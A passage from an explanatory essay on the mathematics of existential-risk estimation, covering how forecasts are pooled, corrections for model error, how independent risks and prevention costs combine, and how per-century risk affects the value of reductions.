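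Bates was more interested in the whole distribution than in any average, and this part of the essay is more convincing. He recommends preparing separately for a low-risk world and a high-risk one, and spending much more on finding out which we live in. In a mixture like the one with 99% and 0.25% risks, that information could be worth more than a small action taken without it.

Several readers objected that the simulation treats the steps as independent. If an optimist gives each step a 10% probability and a pessimist gives each 99%, their totals are one in a million and 94%, and weighting them equally produces a mean of 47%. Drawing each step at random from one or the other produces a mean of only 2.6%, because most simulated worlds then contain a few of the optimist's low estimates. But if the pessimist is right about the first step, that is some reason to trust the pessimist about the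 second.

When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers together, the mean was 17.3%, so mixing answers from different respondents had cut it nearly in half. Bates thought an error of this size was tolerable when people disagree by factors of ten or more. That may be right, but the error would still nearly halve the estimated value of any project that removes a fixed fraction of the risk. The geometric mean is also sensitive to extreme answers. Leaving out the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question raised it from 1.6% to about 7%.

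In a reply to the essay, Jenner questioned the model itself. The model lists six things that must all happen before a catastrophe, which lowers the estimated risk. A model listing many separate ways to fail would raise the estimate, and Jenner thought it would be just as misleading. If Bates had asked about six things that must all go right, the same method would have made survival look unlikely.

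Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticises "linear" models in which catastrophe happens only if several layers of protection all fail. Grossi argues that for someone with no reason to favour any particular probability, relationships between the layers make doom more likely than it first appears. Uncertainty about a shared failure rate can have this effect. If each of four layers fails independently with a 50% chance, all four fail 6.25% of the time. If the layers instead share a single unknown failure rate, equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, each layer still has a 50% chance of failing, but the chance that all four fail is 20%.

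### Pooling forecasts

The choice of average matters again when people combine different forecasters' guesses. In a 2023 survey, the largest of its kind, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A project that removes 1% of the risk would avert 500 microdooms using the median and 1,620 using the mean.

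Forecasters can disagree much more than that. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a sceptical group put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Suppose a panel has 100 members who each give one of these two answers:

| Pooling method | 60 sceptics, 40 concerned | 40 sceptics, 60 concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 25% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.0% | 3.2% |
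| Arithmetic mean | 10.1% | 15.0% |

Replacing 20 sceptics with 20 concerned members multiplies the median by 250, the geometric mean by about three, and the arithmetic mean by one and a half. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the minority's answers are, so on the first panel it would still be 0.1% if the concerned members all said 90%. The geometric mean weights answers near 0% or 100% very heavily, and a single answer of exactly 0% makes it zero. Bates avoided this by changing answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%.

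The right way to combine forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. If one group has the correct theory of the world and we can't tell which, each answer is the risk if that group's theory is correct, and the arithmetic mean follows from the rules of probability. If everyone is making noisy guesses from the same evidence, the geometric mean or the median may do better, because a few wild guesses near 50% can dominate the arithmetic mean of a small risk. The geometric mean of the odds also gives the same result whether forecasters who receive the same new evidence update before or after pooling.

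Combining forecasts based on separate evidence requires yet another method, and the result can fall outside the range of the individual forecasts. In Lohn's example, two independent experts put the risk at 15% and 20%. If both started from even odds, each has found evidence against catastrophe, and combining it gives a risk of 4.2%. But if both started from a 10% risk, each has found evidence for catastrophe, and the combined risk is 28%. Nobody can choose between these figures without knowing what the experts believed beforehand.

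Lohn mainly objects that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. An expert who says 25% might have strong evidence that the chances are one in four. Another who gives the same figure might have a little evidence for catastrophe, three times as much against it, and otherwise know almost nothing. Lohn suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would help in deciding whether to pay for more research, but they don't replace the probability in an expected-value calculation.

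A survey may miss forecasters' own uncertainty, because the spread of their single best guesses shows only how much they disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that only about half of the variation in experts' forecasts about AI came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

Agreement among answers can also mislead. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models answered the 2023 survey question. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. With so little spread, the choice of average matters much less. But many of these models learned from similar text, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent experts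 would be. The choice of respondents can also matter more than the choice of average. Before a public event at Harvard about the same risk, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, three times the mean among the surveyed researchers.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Very small risk estimates have a further problem, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, illustrate with a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report really gives the chance of catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

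P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The risk from a flawed argument is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate of one in a billion. If the catastrophe happened, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the report.

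A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is a fairly generous assumption for the report. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

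The paper's main test case is the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. One analysis put the chance that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York would produce a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the safety case. It counted Earth's survival so far as evidence that such collisions are safe, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Despite the flaw, their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

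This is why P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong, matters so much. A bad argument for safety isn't evidence of danger, and Ord and colleagues admit that they have very little idea what value to use. If the chance of catastrophe would be one in a billion even without the argument, the correction is negligible. Their case is much stronger against extreme figures. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. For the overall risk to be that low, someone would have to be almost perfectly certain of the physics, the model and the arithmetic.

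Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't prohibit everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the argument to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion is right, the risk is still about one in ten million.

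A second, independent safety argument can reduce the risk left by a possible flaw in the first. Suppose it has a one-in-ten chance of failing when the first one does, and the chance of catastrophe if both fail is still one in a thousand. The risk then falls from about one in a million to one in ten million, which saves about 7,200 expected lives among 8 billion people. Refining the original calculation from one in a billion to one in ten billion saves about seven. Mangano and Steven Giddings took the better approach of adding arguments in their 2008 study of the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would keep an electric charge, and that even stable, uncharged ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

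The possibility of model error also limits how pessimistic an estimate can reasonably be. The imagined researcher put humanity's chance of survival at 1 in 10²⁰. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the reasoning behind that number is flawed, and a 1% chance of survival if it is, the overall chance of survival is 1 in 100,000. Doubling the odds of survival is then worth about 80,000 expected lives among people now alive, instead of practically none, and almost all of that value comes from worlds in which the researcher is wrong.

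## Several catastrophes at once: why risk reductions and benefits do not simply add

Humanity has to survive every existential danger it faces, not just the largest. If the dangers are independent, so that the outcome of one tells us nothing about the others, the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the separate chances:

S = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Raising s₁ by one percentage point therefore raises S by less than a point. The improvement only helps if nothing else kills everyone, so we have to multiply it by the chance of surviving all the other dangers.

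Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give an example with two very dangerous risks:

| | Chance of surviving the first | Chance of surviving the second | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 4% | 40% | 1.6% |
| After improving the first | 9% | 40% | 3.6% |
| After improving the second | 4% | 80% | 3.2% |
| After improving both | 9% | 80% | 7.2% |

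Raising the chance of surviving the first risk from 4% to 9% helps more than raising the chance of surviving the second from 40% to 80%. The two chances are multiplied together, so the first change multiplies the overall chance of survival by 2.25, while the second only doubles it.

The last row shows that each improvement also makes the other more valuable. Separately they add 2 points and 1.6 points, but together they add 5.6. By contrast, two projects that each halve the *same* risk achieve less together than the sum of their separate effects.

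### Dividing a budget between risks

Elga and colleagues work out how to divide a fixed budget between several independent risks. Let sᵢ be the chance of surviving risk i, and let aᵢ be the amount by which spending the whole budget on that risk would raise this chance. Assume that half the budget would achieve half as much. A little more money for risk i then raises the overall chance of survival by a proportion that depends on aᵢ/sᵢ. They call the inverse, sᵢ/aᵢ, the "complacency" of a risk, because we can be complacent about a risk if we will probably survive it anyway, or if money does little to improve our chances.

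The rule is to start with the risk that has the lowest ratio. Spending on it raises its survival chance, and so its ratio. Once that ratio reaches the next lowest, any further money is split equally between the two risks, and so on until the budget runs out. If k risks end up with some money, each gets 1/k of the budget, plus the average starting ratio of those k risks, minus its own starting ratio.

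Suppose there are three risks:

| | Chance of survival now | Gain from the whole budget (points) | Ratio | Best share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 20% | 20 | 1.00 | 62.5% |
| Risk B | 50% | 40 | 1.25 | 37.5% |
| Risk C | 80% | 15 | 5.33 | 0% |

The first quarter of the budget goes to A, which brings its ratio up to B's. A and B then split the rest. This raises the overall chance of survival from 8% to 16.9%. Splitting the money equally among the three risks would raise it to only 14.4%, as would spending it all on B, where money buys the most percentage points.

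### How people divide the budget

Elga and colleagues tested whether people's intuitions follow this rule. They asked American volunteers to imagine running an organisation with $100 million to spend on three independent risks. For each risk, the volunteers saw the chance of disaster and how much the full budget would lower it. The volunteers had to minimise the chance that at least one disaster happened.

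The researchers wrote 120 tasks and chose the numbers so that the best answers covered the whole range from putting everything on one risk to an even split. Each volunteer did six tasks. In the first experiment, 783 of 1,199 recruits finished and passed an attention check.

The volunteers' allocations were too even. The paper measures evenness by entropy, which is 0 if all the money goes to one risk and 1.10 if each risk gets a third. The best allocations had an average entropy of 0.83, and the volunteers' had 1.03. Some of this gap may come from averaging different people's answers. If half of a group puts everything on one risk and half puts everything on another, the group's average is evenly divided between the two even though nobody's answer was.

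The volunteers also gave more money to risks that responded well to spending, as they should, but they paid too little attention to the chance of surviving each risk. To measure this, the researchers fitted a simple heuristic, in which people treat the two considerations separately instead of dividing one by the other. Each risk gets a score

wᵢ = −βₛ × (sᵢ/Σs) + βₐ × (aᵢ/Σa)

and its share of the budget is proportional to e raised to the power wᵢ. A larger βₛ means more attention to the chance of survival, and a larger βₐ means more attention to how well money works.

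A second experiment used the same tasks with new volunteers and two other ways of presenting them. One described how much spending would raise the chance of *avoiding* each disaster. The other added the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that chance, which is 1 + aᵢ/sᵢ. A volunteer who saw these factors could rank the risks correctly without any calculation. Altogether, 2,072 people passed the checks:

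| Presentation | People | Correlation with best allocations | Correlation with fitted heuristic | βₛ | βₐ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower chance of disaster | 783 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 2.39 |
| Higher chance of avoiding it | 797 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 2.94 |
| The same, with multiplying factors | 492 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 3.31 |

Fitting the heuristic to the *best* allocations gave a βₛ of 3.63 and a βₐ of 2.98, with a correlation of 0.87, so a rule this simple can closely approximate the best allocations. In the first experiment, people gave the chance of survival about a quarter of the weight it needed, and responsiveness about four-fifths.

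The heuristic has an advantage because the researchers could adjust two numbers to fit the data, while the optimal model has none. But it still fits better after a correction for this. In the first experiment it explains 71% of the variation in average allocations, against 55% for the optimal model. In the second it explains 84% and 75%, against 27%. The researchers also checked whether people had tried to maximise the *sum* of the survival chances, which would mean giving all the money to the most responsive risk. This didn't match the answers either.

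Neither new presentation helped, and the weaker correlations suggest that both may have made the answers slightly worse. The multiplying factors confused many people, since 59% of that group failed the attention check, compared with about 34% in the others. The paper also reports that average allocations did not differ between presentations (p = 1.00), but this test could not have found a difference, because three shares of one budget always average a third. The correlations of 0.83 to 0.90 between the groups' answers are better evidence that people reasoned similarly across the presentations.

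Elga and colleagues compare the problem to shopping. People are fairly good at choosing groceries by price per ounce, where each item's value doesn't depend on the rest of the basket. They are worse at choosing projects by risk reduction per dollar when the projects' effects multiply. The researchers suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with the total risk it would leave. That seems sensible, but they didn't test it, and they haven't repeated the experiments with policymakers.

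### When adding is accurate enough

The volunteers' mistake matters most when survival is unlikely. One task in the paper had disaster probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leave a 0.08% chance of surviving all three. In a forum discussion of the paper, Vasco Grilo objected that real extinction risks are much lower. He thinks humanity's chance of surviving the near future is close to 100%, in which case we can just add the reductions.

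His argument uses two risks, r₁ and r₂. If we reduce them by d₁ and d₂, the chance of survival rises by

(1 − r₂)d₁ + (1 − r₁)d₂ + d₁d₂

When neither risk is above 10%, both brackets are at least 0.9. The last term is negligible for small projects, so the total is close to d₁ + d₂. Grilo concludes that a funder should choose the project that reduces risk by the most percentage points per dollar, as long as returns don't diminish.

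Elga largely agreed. He compared making the same small improvement to the chance of surviving either of two risks. If those chances are 90% and 99%, the gain in the overall chance of survival is 10% larger when the improvement is made to the worse risk, because 99/90 = 1.10. If they are 80% and 99%, the gain is 24% larger. He added that Ord had also noted, in Appendix D of *The Precipice*, that the effect is very small when every risk is close to zero.

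The interaction between risks grows quickly as the risks get larger. Suppose there are two independent risks of 80% and 20%. The chance of surviving both is 16%. Eliminating the smaller risk raises this to 20%, and eliminating the larger one raises it to 80%. The larger risk is four times as big, but eliminating it increases the chance of survival by sixteen times as much, 64 percentage points compared with 4.

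Grilo's 10% limit works well for ranking projects but is less reliable for estimating a project's value, because many modest risks can combine into a large one. With ten independent risks of 10% each, humanity has a 35% chance of surviving them all, and reducing any one risk by one percentage point raises that chance by only 0.39 points. The ranking is still right because the values of all ten projects shrink by the same factor, but someone who counted the full point when comparing one of them with bednets would overestimate its value by a factor of about 2.6.

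Ord's estimates, 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 6 for all existential risks together, are low enough that adding risk reductions is a good approximation. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving everything except AI is 93%, so a one-percentage-point cut in AI risk lowers total risk by 0.93 points. Other uncertainties in the calculation are far larger than this 7% correction. But for someone who estimates the other risks at 90% combined, the same cut lowers total risk by only 0.1 points.

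How risks combine also affects how the world should divide its money among them. Ord proposes a "Principle of Proportionality": if risks are equally tractable, or we can't tell which is more tractable, each should get resources in proportion to its contribution to the total risk. *A critique of The Precipice* praises Ord's mathematics of combined risks but objects that he never justifies this principle. It traces the principle to an article by Cotton-Barratt, who had stated it as a conjecture.

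One possible justification is that "equally tractable" means 1% more spending on any risk removes the same percentage of it. The next dollar then removes an amount proportional to the remaining risk divided by the money already going to it. Moving money between risks can't help once that fraction is the same for all of them, which happens when spending is proportional to the remaining risk. This assumes the risks are small enough to add. If they are large and independent, spending should be proportional to the *odds* of each catastrophe. For remaining risks of 10% and 1%, the best split is 11 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. For 80% and 20%, it is 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

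The readers' other objection, which is harder to answer, is that some risks clearly respond better to effort than others. They suggest that scientists understand dangerous pathogens much better than they understand how advanced AI might go wrong. If so, it is a poor starting assumption that all risks are equally tractable.

### Risks that affect each other

All these formulas assume that the risks are independent. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises the habit of treating AI, pandemics and nuclear war as nearly separate problems, each with its own share of the danger. How much the assumption matters depends on how the risks are connected.

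Suppose there are two risks of 10% each:

| Connection | Total risk | Reduction from eliminating one (points) |
|---|---|---|
| They never occur in the same world | 20% | 10 |
| They are independent | 19% | 9 |
| They always occur in the same worlds | 10% | 0 |

In the last case, every world saved from one catastrophe suffers the other, so protecting against only one is useless. Real risks could be partly like this if, for example, badly governed worlds tend to handle all risks badly.

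One danger can also cause another. EA Forum's *Compound existential risk* gives the example of climate change increasing international tension, which sets off a race to build AI. Suppose a crisis has a 20% chance of happening and can't destroy humanity by itself, but would raise the chance of some other existential catastrophe from 5% to 15%. Preventing the crisis lowers existential risk by two percentage points. An estimate that included only the catastrophes each danger causes directly would put the value of preventing this crisis at zero.

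### Layers of defence

Multiplication works differently inside a single risk. In the three-stage model that Howes discusses, a disaster must start, spread and then kill everyone left to cause extinction. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, calls the defences against these stages prevention, response and resilience. If terrorists make a deadly virus, prevention means stopping them from releasing it, response means containing the outbreak before it becomes a global catastrophe, and resilience means that some people survive and rebuild. Some communities might survive because they have no outside contact for months at a time, and others because they have years of stored food.

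Here the chance of *extinction* is the product of the layers' failure rates, so halving any one of those rates halves that chance, as in Howes's model. If prevention fails 20% of the time, halving its failure rate takes a cut of ten percentage points, compared with half a point for resilience that fails 1% of the time when it is needed.

A funder who looked for the largest cut in percentage points would therefore favour prevention for no good reason. If spending 1% more on a layer lowers its failure rate by the same percentage for all three layers, the best plan is to spend equally on them, however much their failure rates differ, whereas with separate risks the larger risk gets more. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly advise investing significantly in every layer, but their advice is about extinction. Prevention and response also save lives in disasters that would never have killed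 everyone, so people who care about those disasters too have a reason to spend more on those two layers.

The paper mentions bad global governance as a condition that weakens every layer at once. Fixing such a condition can reduce the risk of extinction by more than it reduces each layer's failure rate. If better governance made each of the three layers fail 10% less often, the risk would fall by 27%, because 0.9³ is 0.729.

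### Catastrophes that make people poorer

Most catastrophes would leave survivors, who would care how much they had left. Economists often measure the benefit of preventing such a catastrophe by society's willingness to pay, the largest fraction of its consumption it would permanently give up to do so. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that these amounts can't simply be added either, and that preventing every catastrophe that is worth preventing when considered alone can be a mistake.

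Their simplest example has two periods, now and later, with consumption of 1 in each if there are no catastrophes. Two catastrophes will certainly happen before the second period unless society prevents them, and each halves later consumption. Welfare in each period is −1/C, where C is consumption, so it is always negative and values closer to zero are better. With this formula, losses reduce welfare more when people are already poor: going from 1 to 0.5 reduces welfare by one unit, and going from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces it by two.

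If society does nothing, later consumption is 0.25, so total welfare is −1 − 4 = −5. Preventing one catastrophe for free would raise welfare to −1 − 2 = −3. Giving up a fraction w of consumption in both periods divides welfare by 1 − w, so society would give up at most 0.40 of its consumption to prevent one catastrophe, because −3 / 0.60 = −5. Preventing both for free would raise welfare to −2, so society would give up at most 0.60 to prevent both, which is less than the sum of the amounts for preventing each one alone, 0.80.

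Now suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project looks worthwhile on its own, because 0.40 is more than 0.35. The second payment takes 35% of what is left after the first:

| Catastrophes prevented | Later consumption before costs | Welfare before costs | Welfare after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 | −5 | −5 |
| One | 0.50 | −3 | −4.62 |
| Both | 1.00 | −2 | −4.73 |

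Preventing one catastrophe is best. With only one left, society would pay at most a third of its remaining consumption to prevent it, less than the 35% that prevention costs. Preventing both is still better than preventing neither. If preventing each one cost 30%, preventing both would be best.

### Choosing which ones to prevent

Martin and Pindyck also build a fuller model, in which many kinds of catastrophe strike at random, can strike repeatedly, and cut consumption permanently. A permanent tax pays for preventing each kind. The model includes relative risk aversion, written η, which measures how strongly people dislike being poorer. In the two-period example, η is 2. At higher values, losses to people who are already poor count for even more.

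For a catastrophe that society would pay a fraction w to prevent, and that costs a fraction τ, define

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

These convert the benefit and the cost into proportional changes in welfare. The best set of catastrophes to prevent is the one with the highest score:

(1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of all the (1 + K)s)

Martin and Pindyck sum this up by saying that benefits add while costs multiply. Each new tax falls on people whom earlier taxes have already made poorer, so it hurts them more than it would have alone. If society is already preventing one catastrophe, with benefit B₁, then preventing a second is worthwhile only if its benefit-cost ratio, B₂/K₂, exceeds 1 + B₁ rather than 1.

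In one of their examples, η is 3, and society would pay 60% to prevent the first catastrophe and 20% to prevent the second. Preventing the second costs 10%, so it would be worthwhile on its own. But after society has paid the full 60% to prevent the first, preventing the second is worth only about 4% of what remains, which is less than it costs.

Choosing the best project first and then the next best doesn't always work. Suppose catastrophe X has a B of 1 and a K of 0.5, while Y and Z each have a B of 0.6 and a K of 0.25:

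| Prevented | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Y only | 1.28 |
| X only | 1.33 |
| X and Y | 1.39 |
| X, Y and Z | 1.37 |
| Y and Z | 1.41 |

Someone choosing step by step would take X, add Y and then stop, since adding Z makes things worse. They would miss the best plan, which leaves X out. In general, the only sure method is to compare every combination, although a catastrophe that costs more to prevent than society would pay is never worth including.

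The same problem arises with small projects if there are enough of them. Suppose there are many minor catastrophes, and society would pay 2% of consumption to prevent each one, at a cost of 1.5%. Every project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but with η at 2, society should prevent only 17 of them, which already takes 23% of its consumption. With η at 4, it should prevent only six. A linear approximation that is accurate for any one project is inaccurate for the whole collection, as with the small gifts that add up to several years' GDP in Jones's model.

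### Seven real catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven possible disasters. The amounts are percentages of consumption, given up permanently:

| Catastrophe | Cost | Would pay (η = 2) | Prevent? | Would pay (η = 4) | Prevent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very deadly virus | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
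| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

Preventing each of the seven catastrophes passes the ordinary test at both values of η, but the best plan prevents only five of them at one value and four at the other. When η is 4, the amounts society would pay to prevent each catastrophe alone add up to 91% of consumption, but it would pay only 44% to prevent all seven together.

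Climate moves ahead of bioterrorism in the ranking as η rises, because a higher η gives more weight to rare, severe losses. The paper assumes that a climate catastrophe has a 0.4% chance of happening each year and cuts consumption by 20% on average. It assumes that bioterrorism is ten times as frequent but cuts consumption by about 3% each time.

Martin and Pindyck call their inputs rough, and some are little more than guesses. For nuclear terrorism they average two estimates, one implying a 50% chance of an attack within ten years and the other 5%. They found no estimate of the cost of preparing for a very deadly virus, so they assumed 2% of GDP. They also leave out nuclear war and asteroids. The table is a useful illustration of the method but weak evidence about which disasters to prevent.

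It also shows that the ordinary test does quite well with these numbers. When η is 2, preventing all seven catastrophes instead of the best five is as bad as losing about 1% of consumption. When η is 4, preventing all seven instead of the best four is as bad as losing about 2%. Preventing none is as bad as losing 22% when η is 2 and 34% when η is 4. A government that approved every project passing the ordinary test would waste some money but get most of the available benefit.

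Governments can usually make a catastrophe less likely but can't rule it out. The model also covers partial reductions, because B is proportional to the fraction of the risk that a policy removes. With η at 2, a society that would pay 50% to eliminate a catastrophe would pay 33% to make it half as frequent. Because the first half of the reduction is worth more than the second, a partial measure taken on its own is worth more than a proportional share of the 50%.

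### When catastrophes kill

The 2015 model counts deaths by converting them into lost consumption. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (Pindyck and Martin 2017) models them directly. Studies of the extra wages people accept for riskier jobs typically put the value of a life at three to ten times a person's lifetime consumption, and the paper uses seven. With that value and η at 2, dying is as bad as losing 88% of one's consumption. A pandemic that killed a random 5% of people, roughly the toll of the 1918 flu in Europe and the United States, would be as bad as cutting everyone's consumption by 26%.

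Pindyck and Martin compare a virus that kills people with a nuclear terrorist attack that only makes people poorer. With η at 2, society would pay 27% to prevent the virus, 15% to prevent the attacks and 36% to prevent both, which is still less than the 42% sum of the separate amounts. If preventing each one costs 5%, preventing both is best. But the rule that benefits add and costs multiply no longer holds, because deaths divide the population into two groups with different levels of welfare. They therefore have to calculate welfare separately for every combination of policies.

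In their model, the threat of the virus raises what society would pay to prevent nuclear terrorism from 12.5% to 15.3%. This result depends on an odd assumption about the dead. The model gives each dead person an imaginary consumption equal to an eighth of a living person's, which shrinks whenever the living become poorer. With η at 2, a given percentage loss therefore counts eight times as much for a dead person as for a living one. If the dead instead had a fixed level of welfare, the threat of the virus would lower the amount slightly, to 11.9%, because fewer people would be alive to benefit from the protected consumption.

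### Why other risks can raise or lower the value of reducing one

A second danger makes reducing the first less valuable in the survival product, but more valuable in Martin and Pindyck's main results. Both conclusions are correct because they come from maximising different things.

The two-period example can produce either result if we change η. When η is 0, a unit of consumption is worth the same to everyone, rich or poor. When η is 1, welfare is the logarithm of consumption. The table gives the share of consumption that society would pay:

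| η | To prevent the only catastrophe | To prevent one of two | To prevent both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 17% | 38% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 40% | 60% |

A second catastrophe has two effects. It leaves less consumption for the first one to destroy, which makes preventing the first less valuable. It also makes people poorer, so each unit of consumption they lose matters more to them. When η is 0, only the first effect exists. When η is 1, the two effects cancel out, and Martin and Pindyck prove that the ordinary cost-benefit test is exactly right in their full model. Above 1, the second effect is stronger. They use values of 2 and 4 because economists who study financial markets and growth usually put η between 2 and 5.

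In expected-value calculations about extinction, each percentage point of survival has the same value whether the starting chance is 10% or 90%, just as each unit of consumption does in the first row, where η is 0. But the chances of surviving independent dangers multiply. If humanity faces two such dangers and has a 50% chance of surviving each, eliminating one raises its overall chance of survival from 25% to 50%, a gain of 25 points, whereas eliminating it would add 50 points if it were the only danger. The chances multiply in the same way when a danger returns century after century.

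Many projects have both kinds of benefit. A programme against pandemics might slightly lower the chance of extinction and prevent smaller outbreaks that would make everyone poorer. If nuclear war became more likely, the first benefit would shrink, because humanity would be less likely to survive to enjoy it. The benefit of preventing smaller outbreaks could grow, because people impoverished by a war would have less to spare when an outbreak came.

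## Risk over many centuries: what a reduction today is worth

Humanity could survive this century and still die out in the next. Anyone who multiplies a change in risk by the value of the whole future therefore has to estimate how long that future would probably last.

Bostrom's 2013 calculation assumes that Earth stays habitable for a billion years, with one billion people alive at any time. That gives 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each, so he values cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) at a hundred million lives. He calls these estimates conservative because they leave out space settlement and minds that run on computers.

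Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates like this can be too high by many orders of magnitude. The three mistakes are using cumulative risk where period risk would be more revealing, ignoring background risk, and assuming that the population will be as large as its environment can support.

### Period risk and cumulative risk

Period risk is the chance of catastrophe in one period, such as a century. Cumulative risk is the chance of at least one catastrophe over many periods. If the risk is r in each of N centuries, the cumulative risk is

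1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

A billion years is ten million centuries. With a 20% risk in each, the chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 10^969,100. Even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long requires a risk of no more than about 1.8 in a million per century. (Thorstad gives 1.6, but the formula produces 1.8.) Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's at 15% to 20%, roughly 100,000 times as high. Thorstad concludes that Bostrom's tiny reduction in cumulative risk amounts to an enormous reduction in risk per century, which would have to continue long after anyone alive today could influence it.

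This is a good reason to doubt that humanity will last a billion years, but it exaggerates what it would take to gain a hundred million lives. At a constant risk of 1.8 in a million per century, humanity would last about 540,000 centuries on average. That is 5 × 10¹⁴ lives, millions of times more than Bostrom's hundred million, which is a tenth of a century's worth of people. To work out how much risk we would have to remove to gain a tenth of a century, we need a model of what happens afterwards.

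### If the risk never changes

Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski devised a simple model, which Thorstad (2022) extends in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. Every century of human existence has the same value, the chance of extinction in each is r, and nothing of value happens after extinction. Humanity has a probability of 1 − r of completing this century, (1 − r)² of completing the next one too, and so on. The expected number of completed centuries is

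E = (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …

Multiplying this by 1 − r gives the same sum without its first term. So E − (1 − r)E = 1 − r, which simplifies to

E = (1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect to complete four centuries, and at 10% it can expect nine. A permanent cut from 20% to 10% therefore adds five expected centuries. A permanent cut from 1% to 0.5% adds a hundred, from 99 to 199, even though it lowers the risk by only half a percentage point instead of ten.

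Suppose that an action changes the risk in this century only, from r to r₁. Every term in the sum then starts with 1 − r₁ instead of 1 − r, so the total becomes (1 − r₁)/r. If r₁ is zero, this is 1/r, which is one more than (1 − r)/r. Removing one century's risk therefore adds one expected century, whether the risk was 20% or 0.1%. This is because people at the end of the safe century face the same prospects that people at its start would have faced without the action, so the action adds only that century.

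| Risk per century | Expected centuries | Added by removing this century's risk | Added by cutting this century's risk by 0.1 points | Added by halving the risk in every century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 1 | 0.005 | 5 |
| 10% | 9 | 1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

Bostrom's hundred million lives amount to a tenth of a century, and gaining this requires removing a tenth of this century's risk. If that risk is 20%, it must fall by two percentage points, two million times the cut of a millionth of a percentage point that he describes. His cut would save about 50 lives.

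Multiplying by a fixed value still works for an action that lowers only this century's risk, because a reduction of d adds d/r centuries, which is linear in d. Bostrom's number is too high on this model because he multiplies by ten million centuries instead of 1/r, which is five when the risk is 20% per century. For permanent cuts, multiplying by a fixed value gives the wrong answer, because the cut also changes the expected length of the future. Using the slope of the curve at 20%, a cut of ten percentage points would add 2.5 centuries, but the true gain is five.

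In this model, a higher risk per century also makes each percentage point removed this century worth less, which is an odd result for people who think the danger is high. If an activist persuades a funder that the risk is 20% per century rather than 2%, each point removed this century is worth a tenth as much. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* is mainly about this tension. He thinks many people who call existential risk both very high and overwhelmingly important have overlooked it.

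Making later centuries more valuable doesn't help much while the risk stays high. Suppose an action removes a tenth of this century's risk:

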